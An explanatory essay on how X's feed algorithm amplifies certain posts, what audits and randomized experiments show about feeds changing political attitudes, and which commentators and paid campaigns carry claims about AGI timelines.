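Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from the algorithmic feed compared with a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. One way to express it is as a ratio:

amplification ratio = share of the algorithmic feed taken up by a type of post ÷ its share of the chronological feed

If posts predicting AGI within five years made up 6 of every 1,000 posts in For You and 4 of every 1,000 in Following, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the algorithm makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it shows such posts less often. Researchers can also compare the number of people reached, which may give a different result because an algorithm can show one person the same author ten times.

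Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter researchers and outside academics, published the largest of these studies in 2022, before Musk bought the company. They randomly assigned about 2 million users to a chronological feed and compared what they saw with what other users saw. The algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no sign that it amplified extreme groups. Random assignment makes the comparison strong, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the company's help.

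Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 US Twitter users, capturing both at the same moment for each user. The algorithmic feeds contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not necessarily prefer those posts.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reused this data to find out which accounts gained exposure. About three quarters of the participants leaned left, so they matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. Together, these 376 people saw 22,900 different accounts in their chronological feeds but only 11,800 in their algorithmic feeds. Exposure was also more concentrated on the top accounts in the algorithmic feeds, which scored 0.46 for concentration, compared with 0.24 for the chronological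 feeds.

Musk's account gained the most reach, appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the algorithmic feeds of 179, or 1.9 times as many. The US president's official account went from 74 participants to 68, a drop of 8%. The average account lost much more reach, with the number of pairs of a participant and an account they saw falling 45%, from 31,900 to 17,700. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of them made the top ten in the algorithmic feeds.

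Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, as in the earlier Twitter study. But the difference disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it, and whether it was verified. This suggests that the algorithm was not responding to political views as such. The study is observational, though, so Musk's replies may have made an account more visible, or he may have replied because it was already becoming popular. The data is also almost four years old, and X has since replaced the ranking model. If Musk's attention still affects visibility, it would matter for AGI claims, because he often posts about AI and owns a company that builds it.

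The most recent audit of what users see on X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US election. A language model controlled each account and played one of 14 characters, which the researchers had built from census data and a survey of political types. Each character had 80 accounts, some of which differed from the rest only in the age, gender or location they showed to X. The agents browsed both feeds and could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

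Across more than 200,000 recorded displays of posts, the For You feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content than the chronological Following feed. For You didn't significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning characters less of it than Following did. Changing an account's stated age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it had opposite effects on different characters, and an average amplification ratio can hide such differences.

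The agents never wrote replies, because the researchers didn't want to add their own posts to X. As a result, X had no data on what would provoke these accounts to reply, even though replying had by far the largest weight of the three reactions in the example. Real users who argue a lot may see more argumentative posts than the agents did.

### When the accounts people follow matter more

A user's own choices can outweigh the algorithm. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) studied 18 automated accounts around the November 2022 US midterms. Each account began by following one Senate candidate, then did nothing except follow more accounts twice a day. Half followed accounts from Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions, and the other half followed people whom their existing contacts had reposted.

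For the study's accounts, the political leaning of the accounts they followed was the best predictor of the leaning of the posts they saw, in both the chronological and algorithmic feeds. The algorithm added a small shift to the right for every group. Recommended posts contained more election rumours for right-leaning and neutral accounts, but all the accounts saw fewer links to low-quality sites in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The accounts never liked anything, which gave the platform little information about their preferences, so the study probably understates the algorithm's effect on active users.

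In the paired feeds from February 2023, participants with the same politics overlapped more in the accounts they saw in their chronological feeds than in their algorithmic ones, so people had sorted themselves by party, by choosing whom to follow, more than the algorithm had sorted them. Someone who follows thirty employees of AI companies will probably read about short timelines to AGI in either feed. The platform still has some influence over whom people follow, because it suggests accounts. An amplification ratio doesn't measure that influence, since posts from those accounts, once followed, appear in the chronological feed too.

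Results from one platform may not hold on another. Duskin and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US election, in which the algorithmic feed showed people a smaller share of content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. Temporary measures that Facebook had in place at the time may explain the result. Other experiments have tested whether such changes to a feed also change people's attitudes.

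### Would a better formula help?

Li and Gao wanted to know which part of X's system helps misinformation spread. Because nobody outside the company can change one part and observe the effect, they built a simplified version of X's 2023 ranking model, adjusted it to match the engagement in the election posts they studied, and simulated how posts would spread under different ranking formulas.

They blame the addition. In a sum, enough likes can always make up for a lack of replies, and Li and Gao see replies and quotes as signs of thought, and likes and reposts as quick reactions. In their simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable sources relative to mainstream ones, and sometimes increased it. A "gate" worked better. It multiplies the ordinary score by a number between 0 and 1:

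new score = ordinary score × σ((*s* − θ) / *c*)

Here *s* is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, *c* controls how sharply the gate closes, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A post with few predicted replies loses most of its score, no matter how many likes it is predicted to get.

The study's title is confusing because unreliable sources got less exposure than mainstream ones. Among the 18,884 posts whose links Li and Gao could rate, those linking to unreliable sites averaged a third as many views, presumably in large part because mainstream outlets have more followers. The advantage they describe is that posts linking to unreliable sites got more exposure than the same posts would get under a stricter formula.

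For claims about AGI, the gate could easily backfire. If θ is 0.1 and *c* is 0.03, the sweeping claim in the earlier hypothetical gets 0.27 from replies, so its score stays almost unchanged at 0.292. The measured post gets only 0.0675 from replies, so its score drops from 0.0925 to 0.023. The sweeping claim now scores about twelve times as high as the measured post, instead of three times. The gate works as intended only if replies reflect thought, and replying "this is nonsense" takes no more thought than a like.

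### No measurement of AI claims

The audits described here sorted posts or accounts by political leaning, toxicity, emotion or the reliability of linked sites. None measured claims about AI as a category, so they can't provide an amplification ratio for AGI claims or show whether X favours short timelines over long ones.

The political results are a poor substitute, since believing in short timelines is neither left-wing nor right-wing. They have also varied. In February 2023, accounts that posted more about politics tended to lose visibility in the algorithmic feed, whereas in November 2024 the feed amplified political posts. The studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a result from one year and subject may not hold for another.

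The concentration on a few accounts seems more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on the subject. If it applies, most users would learn about AI progress from fewer people than a chronological feed would show them. The finding about agitating posts might also apply, in which case feeds could promote both "AI will take your job by summer" and "AI is a fraud".

The data released by Milli and colleagues would make a first measurement easy. It covers about 205,000 displays of posts and dates from less than three months after ChatGPT's release. If one display in 500 showed a post about how far AI will go, there would be roughly 400 such displays, or 200 in each type of feed. Chance alone could easily move the ratio between the two feeds by 20% in either direction. If the posts were split into four types, such as short timelines, long timelines, warnings and mockery, each type would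 have only about 50 displays per feed, and chance could move each ratio by nearly 50%. The uncertainty is even larger because the same popular post often appears in many users' feeds. An audit of AI claims would therefore need either feeds from far more users or users who see a lot of posts about AI.

### Other features that affect AI claims

X shows a view count under each post. The count measures how often the post was displayed, not how many people read it, but people may still take 20 million views as a sign that a claim is important or widely accepted. Views are also highly concentrated. Among the posts whose links Li and Gao could rate, the top tenth received 98% of all views.

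Quote posts let users repost something with a comment above it. People often use them to mock or correct a claim, which shows their followers the claim as well as the criticism. About 11% of the election posts in Li and Gao's collection were quote posts. Audits can miss this kind of exposure. Efstratiou and colleagues, for example, did not count a post if a participant saw it only inside someone else's quote or above a reply. A prediction of AGI by next year that spread mainly through mocking quote posts would look much less visible in their data than it was.

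X also hosts long articles, and a detailed argument about timelines may need that much space. But someone can read for twenty minutes, learn a lot and leave without pressing anything. X does give some credit for attention, though Mick puts the bonus for staying on a post for ten seconds or more at just 0.385. In October 2026, Musk said that X was building models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This could help long arguments about AI if X rewards minutes spent reading, or hurt them if it rewards completion, because people finish short posts more often.

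The evidence for a claim about AI is usually outside the post, in a paper or a company's report. According to Mick, a click is worth 0.274, less than half as much as a like, while copying a post's link to share it is worth 20. An author therefore gains little when readers check the source. Mick also found a rule, currently switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew far more link clicks than usual. The rule seems to target clickbait, but a post linking to an interesting new paper could also trigger it. Messing noted in 2023 that Twitter apparently removed some posts that linked to its competitors.

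**Paid verification.** A blue tick once meant that Twitter had confirmed who someone was. Since late 2022, people have been able to buy one, so the tick no longer distinguishes a researcher at an AI laboratory from an anonymous enthusiast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the 2023 ranking code also multiplied paying users' scores by between two and four. Their audience does not grow by the same factor, because a weak post can still rank below others and a strong one might have been near the top already.

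In the feeds from February 2023, paying accounts gained no more visibility than unverified ones, while accounts with the old, free verification lost some. Those feeds predate the code's release by a month, and the accounts may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Some paying users can also earn money from engagement, which gives them a reason to provoke it.

**Crowd-written corrections.** X's Community Notes let volunteers attach a correction or some context to a post. Other volunteers rate each note, and a simple majority isn't enough for X to display it. In the basic version of the method, a program tries to explain every rating as

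rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program infers people's viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom in the ratings. If one camp likes a note and the other does not, the program attributes the ratings to viewpoint, and the note's quality score stays low. A note gets a high quality score, and appears under the post, when people from both camps find it helpful.

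This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but the main division the program detects among American raters is between left and right. A note on an AI claim could win support from both sides even if all its supporters were AI sceptics, or all were enthusiasts. Notes also need time to collect ratings. For You drops posts after 48 hours, according to Mick, so a note that appears on the second day misses most of the people who saw the claim there.

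Notes are most useful for claims that someone can check today. Volunteers can point out that a company edited its demonstration video, that a test score came from the company's own unpublished test, or that a quoted researcher never said what the post claims. They can do little to check a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2029.

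## Does changing the feed change what people think?

Researchers can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveying everyone in the study. No major experiment of this kind has measured beliefs about AI. Existing experiments measured political attitudes, and at first sight their results conflict.

### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest effect on opinions, from an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they normally used. About three quarters used the algorithmic feed, For You, and the rest used the chronological feed, Following. YouGov then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some had to switch. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping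 to their assigned feed for about seven weeks and answering a second survey. 4,965 people finished, and 85% of them said they had kept to the feed always or most of the time.

This amounts to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched it off. The table shows how the four groups answered at the end, in percent.

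| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved these answers by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points, all in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indices and measured the shifts in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. Policy priorities moved by 0.11 standard deviations, views on the Trump investigations by 0.08 and views on the war in Ukraine by 0.12. An index combining all these questions moved by 0.12, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the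 55th.

People's party support and satisfaction with life did not change. Neither did affective polarization, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of the political attitudes. A small sample doesn't explain this, since this part of the study had three times as many participants as the part that switched the algorithm on. The overall index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the change would have been about −0.12.

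The table also shows a pattern consistent with a lasting effect. People who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along, and people who switched it off stayed close to them too. Only the people who kept the chronological feed throughout stand apart. Some of that difference might have existed anyway, because users of the chronological feed were slightly older and more often white and college-educated.

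### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic feed (For You) and their chronological feed (Following). For You contained 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts from political activists than Following, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

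The recorded feeds support this. By the end, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. In the same way, someone could easily follow an excitable AI commentator after one viral post in March and still be reading that person's predictions in June.

The mechanism is plausible but not proven. The evidence on following comes from only the 556 people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names. More importantly, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that the effect persists relies on comparing two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to posts, for example because they like to control what they read. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted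 for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample is too small to be sure. If this is right, the algorithm mainly pushed people further in a direction they already leaned.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

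Before this study, the best evidence suggested that feeds had little effect on attitudes. It came from three experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. The experiments altered participants' feeds for three months, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not detectably change. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a second experiment, which removed reshared posts from Facebook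 feeds. People saw less political news, but their opinions again did not detectably change.

The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), covered 23,377 Facebook users. It reduced the share of posts from sources with the user's own political leaning from 54% to 36%. None of the eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims, changed. Another study, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found no detectable effect from removing political adverts for six weeks.

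These results are compatible with the ones from X. The Meta experiments took something away from people who had used an algorithmic feed for years, and switching the algorithm off had no effect on X either. A Facebook experiment that switched the algorithm on for people who had never used it might have found an effect, but by 2020 such people would have been hard to find. The studies also measured different outcomes. Several of the Meta measures concerned polarization and feelings about the parties, which did not change on X either, and the Meta experiments did not ask about Ukraine's president, as the X study did.

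Nyhan and colleagues could also have missed small effects. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the shifts on X were between 0.08 and 0.12. And political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, compared with nearly half of the posts in the feeds recorded on X.

The Meta researchers, quoted in Euronews (2023), suggested three possible explanations: the changes may not have lasted long enough, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people get information elsewhere. Iyer adds that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. The comparison group also wasn't using the ordinary algorithm, because Facebook had temporary election measures in place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political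 positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, calls the X findings "complementary rather than contradictory" to the Meta ones.

### Changing one kind of post

Switching between two feeds changes many posts at once, so it is hard to tell which posts mattered. A browser extension can rearrange a feed as it loads and change only one kind of post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans.

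A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, such as support for political violence. For one group, the extension moved posts with at least four of these far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. For another, it added such posts, so people saw 23% more. Each group had a separate control group with an unaltered feed. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anything from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees.

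Three quarters of the participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. The researchers gave that survey the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

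In a later, larger test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X together, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted posts that were constructive or likely to appeal to both parties, and one added articles from 95 credible news outlets. On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. Only three of the ten outcomes the team had planned to test changed.

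News knowledge did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained up to 15% added news. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes better feeds will teach the public what AI can do. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so most of what participants read was probably unchanged.

### When clicks change the ranking

In all these experiments, the researchers or the platform decided how to rank posts, and participants' reactions had little influence on what other participants saw. On a real platform, one user's likes affect other users' feeds. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to study this feedback loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, first released in October 2025.

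Each participant saw ten articles about one event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right, and clicked on one. They then said whether they would like or share it. Every click raised the article's popularity, and more popular articles moved up the list for later participants:

popularity gained = (1 + η if liked or shared) × (1 − λ if the list is for another political group)

Here η is the reward for active engagement and λ is the degree of personalization. With both at zero, everyone sees the same list and only clicks count. With η at 100 and λ at 1, an article that someone clicks and shares gains 101 points, but only in the list shown to people on that person's side.

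The researchers first measured how 432 people responded to randomly ordered lists of articles. An article one place higher got about 9% more clicks, which adds up to roughly twice as many for the top article as for the tenth. People with strong political views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. In a second experiment with 1,534 people, the personalized ranking that rewarded engagement led left-leaning and right-leaning participants to click about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side. Clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%.

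So the most opinionated people chose what their more moderate neighbours saw. The same could happen with posts about AI if the people who are surest about AGI, whether they expect it next year or never, also like and share the most. Nobody has checked whether they do. The experiment also measured clicks, not opinions, and its reward for sharing was extreme. In the accompanying simulations, the ranking made a large difference for news about vaccination and a smaller one for immigration and climate change, where people clicked on partisan articles whatever the ranking.

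### Effects on the whole network

An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds leaves the rest of the platform as it was. If X changed its algorithm for everyone, it would reward different posts, and people would start to write them. Milli and colleagues' *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) makes this criticism of the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Stray and colleagues say the same of their own work, and expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings.

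*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a simulation to try to capture some of what such experiments miss. Its model describes how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, with one stage for what users see and another for whether they retweet it. The researchers adjusted the model to match each month's real retweets, then replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and ran the model again.

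In every simulation where all users switched, they spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. When only 10% switched, audiences still became less separated in 86% of simulations. Pisani and colleagues argue that individual-level experiments could not have detected this, because separation is a property of the whole network and can't be measured from any one participant's survey answers.

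That is true, but their model can't test the most interesting finding from X. It assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, so nobody in the simulation can discover a new account and keep engaging with it. The model also takes the number of posts from each politician and outlet as given, so it leaves out changes in what people write. The direction of the result is also open to doubt, because real chronological feeds from February 2023 divided people by party more than algorithmic ones did. The two studies measured separation differently and in different countries, so neither refutes the other, and neither measured what people believed.

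### Would beliefs about AGI move more easily?

There is a good argument that changing the feed would change beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Gauthier and colleagues measured views on policy and current events partly because they expected them to be less rigid than party loyalty, and those were the views that moved. Beliefs about AGI's arrival should be even less rigid, since few people seem to have a settled timeline and neither major American party has a position on the date. Someone who has never thought about the question has no earlier opinion to defend when they read a confident prediction.

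The details of the X experiment weaken this argument a little. The shift seems to have come from people who already leaned towards the message, and the change in views on the Trump investigations was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. Similarly, a post predicting AGI by 2028 may mainly persuade people who already suspected it was close, and leave those with no opinion unmoved.

The opposite argument is that most people don't care enough about AI for a feed to reach them. Politics filled nearly half of the recorded feeds on X, and posts about AGI must fill far less of most people's. If someone scrolls past those posts, the algorithm may show them fewer. Following new accounts may have made the political effect last, but that person is unlikely to follow an AI commentator. Any opinion they did pick up might change with the next post on the subject, just as the anger and sadness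 in the reranking experiment faded.

Even if feeds do change people's AGI timelines, the effect on the average user would be hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That is about 1,100 people per group for an effect as large as the one on X (0.12), and nearly 18,000 for an effect a quarter as large, which a study the size of Gauthier's could easily miss.

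Both arguments may be right, but about different people. Feeds probably have little effect on when users who ignore AI expect AGI to arrive. They could have a considerable effect on the expectations of users curious enough to follow an account or two after a post catches their attention. Much would depend on whether those accounts belong to people who expect AGI soon or to people who think it is hype.

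## Which commentators carry claims about AGI, and what do they gain?

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, throughout a presidential campaign to see how radio and newspapers changed their minds. The direct effect was small. Many people had instead picked up ideas from a friend or workmate who followed the campaign closely. This finding led to the two-step flow theory, in which ideas pass from the media to a few attentive people, called opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else.

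The theory seems to fit AGI, because few people read AI research and many hear about it from someone who does. But the opinion leaders in Ohio were acquaintances, and people trusted them partly because they had no obvious reason to push a view. Someone who explains AI to 300,000 subscribers usually earns a living from it or has a cause to promote. Algorithmic feeds can also cut out the second step by showing a company leader's post to a person who follows nobody in AI.

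### Who the commentators are

Company leaders have the most money at stake. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects several of their predictions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke in September 2024 of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and said in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI. That April, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a funding round led by SoftBank. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, had announced in January that AGI was "coming very, very soon", in a speech that Hanna and Bender quote in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). The timing can't show whether the predictions brought in the money, but OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and needed investors who believed in its future. Talk of AGI probably helps with hiring too, since many researchers want to work wherever AGI will happen first.

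AI lab employees also post under their own names. They can seem more candid than their employer, though many own shares in it. One Anthropic employee put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to TechSpot's *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat* (2026). Another, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a viral thread.

Many independent researchers used to work at AI companies. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later launched Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could evade human control. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes his appearances in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in a film trailer with 5.8 million views. Such researchers gain a reputation and the attention of politicians,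 and their organisations need donors. Safety advocates, such as the British nonprofit ControlAI, mainly want new laws.

The best-known sceptic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence". Sceptics also have things to sell. Marcus writes books and a newsletter, and Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, in their essay.

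Podcasters such as Dwarkesh Patel, who announced a much shorter timeline in November 2026, interview many of these people at length. Patel earns money from sponsors and depends on well-known guests continuing to accept his invitations. A podcaster in that position has some reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories, though hard questions also attract listeners.

Other accounts mostly repackage AI news and research. Drew Spartz's YouTube channel, Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers, and one of its videos reached 10 million views. YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators. At a hypothetical $3 per thousand views, that video would have earned Spartz $30,000.

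### Who pays for posts about AI

AI companies, political groups backed by the industry and AI safety organisations all pay people to make posts and videos.

The companies mostly buy advertising for their products. In 2025 Microsoft recruited some of America's most popular influencers to persuade young people that its Copilot assistant was as cool as ChatGPT (Forgash, 2025). Leading AI companies now offer creators five- to seven-figure dollar budgets, according to 字母榜's *AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026), a Chinese report on the American market. One agent quoted in the report may charge big AI companies 20–30% more than a creator's usual rate, because creators who accept such work now risk losing followers.

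OpenAI drew criticism in August 2026 when it invited about 30 creators to a resort in New York state where rooms cost around $2,000 a night. It described the trip as an educational event connected with a new product, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI did not answer when Business Insider asked whether it had paid the guests or required them to post, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026). One guest's video had fewer than 15,000 plays early in the row, while two videos criticising the trip had more than 500,000 combined.

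The political groups have much more money. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. An offshoot, Build American AI, campaigns for federal AI regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

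In April 2026 a marketing agency, using a brief from Build American AI, offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about AI and China. One sample script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" According to *The Influence Machine*, which retells reporting by WIRED, the agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, and viewers would not learn who had paid.

A larger operation may have run on X. Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November 2026, identifies more than 80 influencers who were "likely" paid to share articles about AI. Dowdell found that their links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI. Most attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's position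 on chip sales, and only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns but much weaker evidence of who its clients were. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so it has an interest in the story.

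It isn't clear what some payments buy. *One of Elon Musk's Loudest Online Boosters* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Musk's America PAC pays an influencer known as ALX for "social media consulting", while ALX promotes Musk's companies and politics. ALX might well praise Musk without being paid.

Safety organisations pay for videos because few people watch their own. ControlAI's YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total at the time of the Washington Post report. A single paid collaboration had 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. It has also spent $8 million on advertisements in key US states, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an essay about who profits from anxiety over AI.

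According to the same essay, a lobbying firm offered Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client. It had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how frightened to look. Hossenfelder refused. Her account is the only evidence, and it is unclear from it whether the client was a safety organisation.

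Payment can influence what people post even when nobody gives them a script. The Frame Fellowship required its creators to devote 60% of their posts over eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave nearly 60 creators free housing in Berkeley in July 2026 if they posted one video a day on any subject. The organisers said they would welcome videos arguing against the danger of extinction. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that its writer watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. Andreessen Horowitz had just finished its own eight-week course for creators.

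Of the three groups of payers, only the safety organisations seem to pay regularly for claims about superhuman AI. The companies mainly buy praise for products they already sell. The political groups buy arguments about China and regulation, but they spend much of their money on things other than posts about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns, including one advertisement that praised a Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

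Nobody knows how much paid content about AI goes undisclosed. In NewsGuard's sting operation *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote election candidates without disclosing the payment. If creators treat paid AI content the same way, audiences will often mistake an advertisement for a personal opinion.

### Is talk of AGI a kind of advertising?

Some critics think that claims about AGI work as promotion even when nobody pays for the post. Belsunces Gonçalves makes the most detailed case, describing such claims as "deep hype": promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. People lose interest in ordinary hype when something promised soon fails to appear, but deep hype can keep attracting money for decades because nobody can show that it has failed.

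On this account, vagueness helps because AGI has no agreed definition, list of uses, arrival date or business model, so each investor can imagine a different product. Hanna and Bender make a similar point about the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas a leaked agreement with Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because believers can always move the date when a prediction fails.

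The critics apply this to warnings too, since a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls such statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at hacking, could be an example. 虎嗅网 points out that its announcement both warned of the danger and listed a price of $125 per million output tokens (roughly, word fragments).

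The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but doesn't compare the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds. Some timelines also don't shift. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he repeated that estimate to Patel in 2023. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper also misdates an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, when it came out in March.

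Glasswing is just as consistent with Anthropic believing the model was dangerous as with Anthropic advertising it. A company with that belief would also have restricted access, warned people, and charged the customers it let in. Restricting access also gives up sales to most buyers, which makes it an expensive way to advertise.

Many people have made sacrifices to issue warnings about AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose valuable shares as a result, though OpenAI later said it would not take them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Resigning can also attract an audience, but someone who only wanted money would have done better to stay.

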